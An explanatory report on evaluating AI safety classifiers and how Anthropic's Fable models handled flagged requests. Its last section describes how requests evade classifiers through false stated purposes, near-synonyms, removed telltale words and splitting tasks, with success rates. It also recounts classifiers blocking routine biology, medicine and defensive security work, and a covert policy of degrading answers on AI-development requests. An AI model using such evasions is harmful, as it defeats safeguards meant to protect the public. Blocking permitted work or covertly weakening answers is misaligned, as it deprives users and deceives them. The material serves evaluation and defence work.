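**A test set's labels reflect its makers' policy, which may differ from the operator's.** HaloGuard gives a bare insult aimed at the chatbot a score near zero because the user isn't asking for help with anything harmful. A test of toxic language would count that as a miss, so Astroware left one such test out of its evaluation. HaloGuard's evaluation results, however high, therefore don't measure how well it would work for an operator who wants to block abuse.

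**Some test labels are wrong.** Astroware attributed about half of the HaloGuard errors it reviewed to incorrect test labels. Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3, a bigger change than the gap between HaloGuard and its best rival.

Astroware reviewed only cases where HaloGuard disagreed with the label, so the corrections could only raise HaloGuard's scores. Astroware calls the corrected scores conservative because it did not review every error, but it also did not review any requests that HaloGuard and the label both got wrong. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

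**The classifier may have trained on the test set.** Public test sets circulate online and end up in training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a small detector, had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 examples from a newer set, JBB-Behaviors, its F1 was 0.000 because it caught none of the harmful requests. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorization. But the drop may partly reflect a change in task, since the detector was built to spot attempts to override a model's instructions and JBB-Behaviors consists mainly of plainly worded requests.

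*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, on prompts from public test sets and on new ones. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on the new prompts and suggests that the models had seen the public ones in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorized. The cause hardly matters to an operator, because real users also send requests that aren't in any public test set.

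**Harmful requests are far more common in tests than in real traffic.** Precision and F1 both fall as harmful requests become rarer. If the smaller HaloGuard kept the same error rates on a service where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, its F1 would drop from 0.91 to 0.04. The real F1 would probably be higher, because ordinary requests are easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in test sets. Operators can only find out how much higher by running the classifier on their own traffic.

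### Accuracy by language

Astroware also tested HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, most of them translated from English. Its results by language group were:

| Language group | Harmless flagged (0.8 billion) | Harmful missed (0.8 billion) | Harmless flagged (4 billion) | Harmful missed (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
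| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indian and Nepali languages | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

On this material, HaloGuard flagged 22.1% of harmless English requests, about the same as for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, and more than for the European group. Astroware concludes that every other language group does much worse than English, but it compares the smaller model's results here with that model's 4.3% false positive rate on the English test sets. For most languages, the change of test set seems to explain the higher rate better than the change of language.

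The last two groups are an exception, and a model five times as large does only a little better on them. However, PolyGuardPrompts includes only one Indian language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If the table reports results on that set, as its averages suggest, it contains no evidence about Tamil or Vietnamese. An operator with users in those languages needs harmful and harmless test requests in each, preferably written by native speakers, since a translated request may not sound like anything a user would type.

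### How many examples a claim needs

A classifier that catches all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If it misses a share m of such requests, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. With n = 300 and m = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones.

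A handy approximation is that no errors in n trials allows an error rate of up to 3/n. The limit rises quickly if there are a few errors:

| Test requests | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After 1 miss | After 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.35% |

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. To show that a classifier flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, a developer must test about 3,000 of them and have none flagged. Harmless requests are easy to collect, but experts take a long time to write harmful ones in a field like virology.

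Comparing two classifiers takes even more harmful requests than measuring one. To reliably distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 92%, a tester would need roughly 3,200 harmful requests for each classifier, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same ones. A two-point lead on a test set with a few hundred harmful requests may well be due to chance.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten trials than to 300, because a classifier that classifies one version correctly will probably do the same for most of the others. Running the same request ten times has a similar limitation. The calculations also apply only to requests like those in the test. They don't cover somebody who keeps rewording a request until it gets through, because those attempts aren't a random sample.

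### LatchBio's test of open classifiers

The public test sets contain little specialist biology. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested six guard models that anyone can download. It used 40 routine research tasks and 33 tasks that conceal a threat, including disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to get past DNA order screening. LatchBio pasted each task's data files into the request, ran each classifier three times and took the majority verdict.

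| Guard model | Threats flagged | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest useful threshold | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Of the other two models, Qwen3Guard refused 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard refused 11. Llama Guard 4 was the only model in the table that flagged threats more often than routine work, and the samples are so small that even this difference could be due to chance. With 33 threats, a measured recall of 76% is consistent with a true recall of about 59% to 87%.

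Llama Guard 4 also tended to put flagged requests in the wrong category. It applied its weapons category, which includes biological weapons, 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to threats. It flagged threats mostly under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. A service that sent only weapons flags to a biosecurity reviewer would have sent mainly malaria and vaccine research.

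The routine tasks that most models refused contained the name of a disease or hazard, such as Salmonella or meningitis. Providing a written biosecurity policy did not prevent this problem in gpt-oss-safeguard. Its reasoning identified a malaria-control project as defensive, but concluded that a specific engineering design would still be too helpful. On the concealed threats, its reasoning led to a "benign" label in 84% of the runs.

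The test was hard for these models because most of them had trained on general harms written in ordinary language, and a disguised genome may be impossible to recognise without looking the sequence up. WildGuard sometimes responded to long DNA sequences by repeating one line over and over. The results are good evidence that a general guard model can't screen specialist biology work, but they don't show how the same models would handle a plainly worded request for a weapon. They also aren't direct evidence about the large laboratories' private classifiers, although LatchBio reports that in an earlier test, the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine requests more often than disguised threats.

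### Ranking and calibration

Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, gives a score instead of a verdict, so LatchBio could check whether a better threshold would have helped. It found that none would have. Shieldstral scored the legitimate work as more dangerous on average, with a mean of 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for threats. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request, was 0.41, while guessing gives 0.5. With 73 tasks, this isn't clearly worse than guessing, but it does rule out a ranking good enough to be useful.

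Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a classifier's scores match how often it is right. If a classifier gives 200 requests a 90% probability of harm and 150 are harmful, the true share is 75% and the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Testers usually group requests by score, measure this gap in each group and take a weighted average. The gaps of about 9 to 14 points that Lek and colleagues found for LLaDA-Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are averages of this kind.

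A developer can often fix poor calibration by using labelled data to adjust the scores, for example by turning every 90% into 75%. This doesn't change the order of the requests, so it can't fix a poor ranking like Shieldstral's. The developer also has to redo the adjustment for traffic with a different share of harmful requests.

### BioTIER's test of whole models

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested how 52 models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. The team works at SecureBio, whose summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, sets out who should get an answer to what:

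| Set | Prompts | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, getting past DNA-order screening | Nobody in normal use |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous topics | Everyone |

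For general users, a model should refuse 398 of the 542 prompts. A model that refused everything would be right 73% of the time, so Marshall and colleagues sensibly report results for the dangerous and harmless prompts separately.

BioTIER counts refusals by the whole system, whether they come from a classifier or the main model, so its results do not measure any classifier's recall. The team sent each prompt ten times, each time as a single message. If the service did not report a refusal itself, three language models judged whether the answer contained what the user had asked for.

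The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so it was unlikely to refuse a student's question about photosynthesis but would probably answer fewer than 76.3% of a virologist's harmless questions.

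The team tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first run:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini's change is the closest BioTIER comes to isolating the effect of a safeguard outside the model. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from the service around the model, and in July almost all of them did. The rate at which it answered harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Google had apparently added a filter that stopped far more of the dangerous requests with little effect on harmless ones, at least on these prompts. Such changes can make a test result for a commercial service out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

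BioTIER did not test evasion, multi-turn conversations or languages other than English. It also did not grade whether answers were correct, so a useless answer to a dangerous question counts as a failure to refuse.

### Matched pairs and a limit on false alarms

A test can control for subject by pairing each dangerous request with a harmless one on a related topic. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, used 104 such pairs from a public biology set. Both systems used Anthropic's Claude Opus, one with a Gemini model as an extra moderator and the other with simple rules about the wording of the answer. Before collecting the results, Mahato set two conditions. Each system had to step in (by refusing, redacting or adding a warning) more often on the dangerous requests than on the harmless ones, and the evidence had to show that it did so on no more than 20% of the harmless ones.

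| System | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Difference | Upper limit for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus with Gemini moderator | 88.5% | 40.4% | 48.1 points | 51.8% |
| Opus with wording rules | 91.3% | 29.8% | 61.5 points | 40.9% |
| Opus's own refusals alone | 88.5% | 29.8% | 58.7 points | Not part of the test |

Both systems easily met the first condition and failed the second. They treated the two halves of a pair differently, but they still interfered with 30% to 40% of the harmless requests. A developer who published only the difference would have hidden this.

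The upper limits account for the small sample of 104 pairs. Mahato's method also adjusted for testing several claims at once. Even with a less strict method, a system could show that its true rate of stepping in on harmless requests was below 20% only if it did so on no more than 13 of the 104 (12.5%). The limits may be too optimistic because some of the pairs were variations on the same original request.

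The last row shows that Opus accounted for nearly all the dangerous requests blocked. The wording rules blocked three more dangerous requests and no harmless ones. The Gemini moderator blocked 11 more harmless requests and no dangerous ones, though some of these may have been badly formatted replies, which Mahato counted against it. Someone who tested only the complete system might have credited the moderator for the system's selectivity, which the moderator actually reduced. An operator who adds a classifier to a model should therefore run the same test with and without it.

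### Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's coverage test and on real traffic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a coverage test, which measures the cybersecurity classifiers' recall on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk tiers of the company's policy, such as ransomware and exploit writing. Anthropic reports that the classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning they flagged essentially every example.

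A test built from the developer's list of forbidden activities can show whether a classifier misses requests in a category the developer already knows about. It is much weaker evidence about requests the developer did not think to include, because the classifiers follow the same list, and anything missing from it is probably missing from both. Trajectory Labs got around the safeguards by splitting tasks into requests that the policy allows, and a test made up of forbidden requests can't detect that weakness.

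BioTIER shows how much omitting one theme from a test set can matter. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. If the specialists had not thought of this theme, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have appeared to miss about 2% of dangerous prompts instead of 3.6%, and the test would not have revealed a gap in nearly every developer's models.

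A saturated test also can't rank classifiers or show improvement, since two that both score 100% may differ greatly on harder requests. And a classifier can reach 100% by flagging too many harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, so its recall has to be judged together with how much legitimate work it blocks.

Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity sessions from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real sessions are better evidence of users' experience than invented requests, but the result still depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as defensive, and people may use a stronger model for different work.

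Anthropic also tested the classifiers on searches for software flaws, using traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. This is a practical way to find such rare requests, but the sample leaves out any that the probes missed. If the classifiers miss similar requests, their recall on the sample will be higher than their recall on all such searches.

A random sample would avoid this problem but would have to be very large. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier misses 10% of them, only about 1 in 100,000 of the requests it passes is harmful. Reviewers would have to read around 300,000 passed requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They can find misses faster by reading the requests that scored just below the threshold, but this won't turn up harmful requests that scored far below it.

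## Handling flagged requests and the cost of false alarms

Once a classifier has flagged a request, the service can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model, hold it for a person to review, or answer it anyway if the user belongs to a verified group. Some of these responses inconvenience a harmless user much more than others, so the choice affects how many false alarms are acceptable. A service that sends flagged requests to a weaker but still capable model can set a lower threshold for flagging than one that refuses them.

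| Response | What a harmless user loses | What a malicious user can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer | Help with requests that the classifier misses |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | Full help with requests that the classifier misses, and the weaker model's help with the rest |
| Hold for review | Time and some privacy | Help with requests that the classifier misses or the reviewer wrongly approves |
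| Allow verified users | Nothing if verified, otherwise the time to apply or the answer itself | Full help, by passing verification or taking over a verified account |

### Refusing and falling back

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that counting refusals as wrong answers cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 93% to 56%. A drop that large means the classifiers stopped roughly four in ten of the questions.

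Sending flagged requests to another model (fallback) loses far fewer successes than refusing them. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The classifiers diverted the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 17.6% of them. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, so the classifiers must have diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of those too, fallback lost about 5 successes per 100 diverted tasks, and refusal would have lost about 23. This estimate is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

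Answering flagged requests with a weaker model can cause much more harm than refusing them, even if the weaker model's help is far less dangerous. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, and answering one causes 100 units of harm with the stronger model and 5 with the weaker one. If the service refuses flagged requests, the average harm per harmful request is 5 units, all of it from requests the classifier missed. If the weaker model answers flagged requests instead, the average is 5 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75 units, nearly twice as much.

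But anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could switch to it. Refusing would therefore not prevent the extra 4.75. When the weaker model is already public, falling back to it adds almost no risk, and the remaining risk on flagged requests is that of the weaker model. Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block the request.

A developer can choose a different fallback model for each subject. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology and AI-development requests to Opus 5 and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. It refuses outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning.

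One false alarm can affect more than one answer. After a fallback, Claude's apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back, but the message that caused the block is still in the conversation and may cause another block. Programs that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface get a refusal for a flagged request unless the developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic warns that even with a fallback, they will get a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit.

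### Holding requests for review

Reviewing every flagged request before the model answers takes a lot of staff. The single classifier in the earlier example flagged 5,095 of a million requests, and 95 of those flagged were harmful. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 255 hours, or a day's work for 32 people, and nearly all of that time would be spent on harmless requests. Few chat users would wait for a review. Review before answering makes more sense where people already expect a delay, such as when ordering chemicals.

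Chat services can instead review conversations afterwards. This can't undo a dangerous answer, but it can prevent later ones and reveal attacks spread over many requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason and partly to find false alarms. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train new models on it.

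Some business customers objected to the data storage. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which the customer keeps the data in its own cloud account and, by default, does any human review itself. A hospital's staff, for example, can probably tell better than an outside reviewer whether a request fits an employee's job. But internal review offers no protection if the organisation itself has harmful aims, so Anthropic's automated checks would have to catch those cases.

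### Allowing verified users

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has the full safeguards, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is only for vetted users. Cybersecurity and biology have separate verification programmes, so someone approved for biology still faces the cybersecurity classifiers. This limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

In 2025, Anthropic described vetting users by hand for exemptions from its classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. Security matters because someone who steals an exempt account does not have to evade the classifier. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges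 that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

These criteria are easier for a drug company to meet than for a student or a two-person startup. Access has also expanded slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. When it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme, but the matching Mythos model was available only to a set of US organisations.

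### Fable 5's launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 4.8 answered in its place if a request involved cybersecurity, most topics in biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic told users whenever this happened. According to the launch announcement, these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The 5% is an average over all users, and some had a much higher rate. Suppose that 4% of sessions concern biology and all of them fall back, along with 1% of the rest. The total is still just under 5%, even though every biology session is interrupted. The figure also includes correctly blocked sessions and counts a session with ten fallbacks only once, so it isn't a false positive rate.

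Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told the news site CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work to Opus 4.8. This work included incident response, attack detection and basic forensics, all of which are defensive. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

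Anthropic expected complaints about false alarms. It wrote in its billing guide for developers that it had tuned the classifiers for robustness first and would reduce false alarms after the launch.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a way of handling flagged requests that isn't in the table above. When a classifier detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as designing a chip to train them, the service let Fable 5 answer but deliberately made the answer worse without telling the user.

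*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original description of the limits. The methods included changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

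Anthropic limited these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its reason for hiding the limits appears in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower set of requests, be ready sooner and cause very few false alarms.

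This is a real advantage, but each false alarm does more damage. Someone whose request falls back knows to check the answer or try another service, whereas someone who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks. They also can't report the mistake, so the developer loses one of its best ways of finding false alarms. And because nobody can tell who is affected, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has reason to suspect sabotage, even if their answer wasn't weakened.

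AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", said users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why, and began visibly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might get more false positives, as its original argument for secrecy implied.

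Some critics still objected after Anthropic made the limits visible. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while keeping others from doing the same, which would increase its lead. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Both objected to the rule itself, but Anthropic has kept it and still diverts a narrow set of requests, including those about distributed training systems and AI chip design.

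### A probe with 120 exam questions

Soon after the launch, an independent test called *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measured how often the classifiers stopped ordinary exam questions. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, and sent each one separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
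|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| **Total** | **43 of 120** |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover after hard exercise.

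Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 60 questions (72%) from the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine, and none from the other four subjects. The rates for single subjects are more useful than the overall rate of 36%, which depends on the tester's choice to draw half the questions from the first group and so doesn't estimate how often Fable 5 blocked real requests. With the same classifier, a set with 5% of its questions from those subjects would have had an overall rate of about 3.6%.

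Those rates are also rough, because the test used only 15 questions per subject. The test report emphasises that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap this large would occur about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The evidence that the classifier blocked a large share of school biology is much stronger, because it blocked all 15 questions, which would be unlikely unless the true rate was above about 80%.

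The computer security result may differ from Lee's experience because the exam questions were about concepts, while Lee was doing practical work, and Anthropic's cybersecurity rules sort requests mainly by action, as the four tiers show. Its biology rule at launch, by contrast, covered nearly the whole subject. However, 0 of 15 is consistent with a true rate of up to 18%.

Every block in the test was a false alarm from a student's point of view, but most were correct under Anthropic's rule at the time, which was to divert nearly all biology questions. Under that rule, the surprising results are the four virology questions that Fable 5 answered. Retraining the classifier to follow its instructions more accurately would have annoyed students more, so Anthropic had to change the instructions.

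In the probe's setup, Claude Code returned an error instead of falling back to Opus. The error message stated that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. According to the test report, one such error can stop the whole job when several AI agents work together.

### The August rewrite

On 6 August, Anthropic introduced a new classifier trained on its rewritten constitution. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the overblocking had become a running joke by then and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. The classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and was also meant to give healthcare workers more help with clinical tasks.

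How much difference a user noticed depends on the share of their fallbacks that biology had caused. If that share was b and other fallbacks stayed the same, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks reduced the total by 0.85 × b. For example, the total would fall by 68% on a chat service where biology caused 80% of fallbacks, but by only 17% in a programming tool where it caused 20%. An operator who knows the percentage drop in all fallbacks can divide it by 0.85 to find the share that biology used to cause.

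Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change, saying only that it had verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That wording would fit a recall of 99% or 95%, but a classifier with 95% recall misses five times as many harmful requests. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a classifier that distinguishes requests better and how much, if any, came from accepting more risk. The original rule blocked so many obviously harmless questions that Anthropic could plausibly have removed most of the false alarms with little loss of recall, but it hasn't shown that it did.

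### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

False alarms in cybersecurity became more common before they declined. In June, researchers bypassed Fable 5's classifiers, and the government's response led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced its return on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Its announcement also calls this a reduction in false positives, but an intervention can also be a correct block. The baseline is the "previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the classifier introduced in July, part of the reduction only reversed the increase that classifier had caused. The reversal can't account for the whole reduction, because Anthropic also reports fewer false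 positives than at the June launch.

The announcement repeats the 85% figure for biology but applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general.

Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about a further 60% and biology blocks by about a further 40%. If all these percentages can be combined, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did before the 5.1 update, and about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. The percentages come from different tests, so the true figures could be quite different. Anthropic still tells users to expect many fallbacks in cybersecurity and does not recommend any Fable model for professional biology research.

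Users can't easily fix some of the remaining false alarms because the cause is in a file or search result they didn't write. Rewording the question doesn't help if the problem is on page 40 of an attached report. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of files, as it does with the number of windows in a long document. If each harmless file independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, a folder of 50 would have about a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

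### Who pays for a refused request

At launch, developers paid nothing when a classifier refused a request before the answer began. Anthropic now charges for these refusals if they come from its classifiers for biology, AI development or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, which can involve huge numbers of attempts. It chose these categories because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Refusals of this kind in other categories, including cybersecurity, are still free.

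At Fable's price of $10 per million input tokens, an attacker who sends 100,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each would pay about $1,000 if all were refused. This might discourage an amateur, but not a well-funded group. A harmless user who attaches 100,000 tokens of research papers would pay up to $1 for each refusal, and then pay separately for Opus's answer. Anthropic credits the cost of having Opus reread text that Fable had already stored, but the user still pays for the refusal, which may have been a mistake.

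False alarms can be common for biologists even when the false positive rate across all users is low. That rate also leaves out dual-use research that Anthropic blocks on purpose. The legitimate researchers most inconvenienced by the biology classifier are therefore also the most likely to pay for refused requests.

### Whether the broad block was worth it

Anthropic's main defence is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". The new classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch, and the model was suspended for nearly three of those weeks. During the remaining weeks, programmers, lawyers and others could use a better model than any Anthropic had previously released to the public. Biologists whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 got answers from the model they would have been using if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.

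This is a good argument for fallback in particular. Refusing those requests outright would have been harder to defend. The argument is less convincing for interrupted sessions and failed automated jobs, which users would have avoided by staying on Opus. It also leaves out a third option besides a broad block and a delay, since Anthropic could have tried to verify more biologists before the launch.

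The defence justifies a temporary restriction better than a lasting one. Around the time of the launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicted that Anthropic would improve its filters without abandoning its aggressive approach, and that has largely happened. Within about two months, patients and students could again get answers to most of their questions, but five months after the launch, professional biologists without verified access still could not use the public model for much of their work.

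## How phrasing and context let requests escape classification

An evasion works when the main model understands a request that the classifier misjudges. The classifier may be misled by a false statement of purpose, handle a language or notation worse than the main model does, judge each request separately, or read only part of what the main model reads. These weaknesses leave different traces and need different remedies, so a defender who discovers an evasion should work out which weakness caused it.

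### False purposes and changed vocabulary

Developers train classifiers to consider a request's purpose, because that is often the only difference between a fire investigator's question and an arsonist's. But a classifier that reads only text can't check whether a stated purpose is true, and anyone can present a harmful request as academic, historical, professional or fictional. Lying about the purpose works better against classifiers that rely more on stated purposes to avoid false alarms.

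Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, measured this with requests to design protein toxins. They had a language model rewrite 50 requests in four ways and gave the results to five classifiers. One was their own BioSafe-Guard, a 340-million-parameter encoder that had learned from biomedical papers before they trained it on 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins. BERT-base is a general-language encoder with the same training examples. The table gives the share of requests flagged, with the original wording measured on the full set of 631:

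| Classifier | Original wording | Posing as a student | Near-synonyms | Posing as medical research | Telltale words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 50.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 52.0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.5% | 12% | 52% | 0% | 8% |
| BERT-base | 97.8% | 98% | 96% | 82% | 54% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 96% | 96% | 92% | 80% |

The three general-purpose guard models missed at least 88% of every reworded set, except that Llama Guard 3 caught about half of the requests with near-synonyms. BioSafe-Guard did far better, but each set had only 50 requests, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 81% to 97% on the research versions and from 67% to 89% on the versions without telltale words.

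BioSafe-Guard probably resisted the false purposes because its harmful training examples were all about toxins and its harmless ones were about ordinary proteins, so it could classify them by subject without using the stated purpose. A scientist who really was developing a drug from venom would probably be blocked too. BioSafe-Guard flagged only 1% of harmless test requests, but Quan and colleagues had made sure that none of those mentioned toxins. A classifier that reads only the text cannot distinguish a false purpose from a real one when the requests are worded identically.

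The same rewording also worked on some main models. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original requests. It produced a sequence that software predicted to be a plausible toxin for 2% of the 50 originals used for rewording, and for 40% to 52% of the reworded versions. Nobody made or tested these proteins. Claude Opus 4.6 produced no such sequence for any version. So a service that relied on GPT-5 to refuse what a general guard model missed would have had much less protection than the two models' separate refusal rates suggested.

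Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, compared different framings of the same harmful aims. They wrote 24 scenarios in areas such as pathogen biology, gene editing and laboratory safety, and presented each with four kinds of framing in five variants, for a total of 480 requests. An automated grader then checked whether each answer contained relevant technical detail, such as materials, quantities or some of the steps:

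| Framing | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.7 Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 13.3% | 27.5% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 43.2% |
| Divided into sub-questions | 11.7% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 67.5% | 63.3% | 40.7% |
| Historical | 5.8% | 15.8% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 34.7% |
| Role-play | 5.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Framing mattered most for DeepSeek, which gave detailed answers more than three times as often to divided questions as to role-play. It hardly mattered for Gemini. Academic framing was the most effective on average, but only by a small margin over divided questions, which worked better on two of the five systems. The set contains no unframed requests, so the results compare the framings with each other but don't show how much any of them helped. Under 6% of each system's answers gave a complete procedure.

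BioDisclose tests whole systems, so it provides little evidence about request classifiers. Only GPT-5.6 Sol visibly blocked requests before the model answered. It blocked 93 of the 480 requests, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how those 93 were framed. For the other four systems, the differences between framings probably come mostly from the main models' own refusals.

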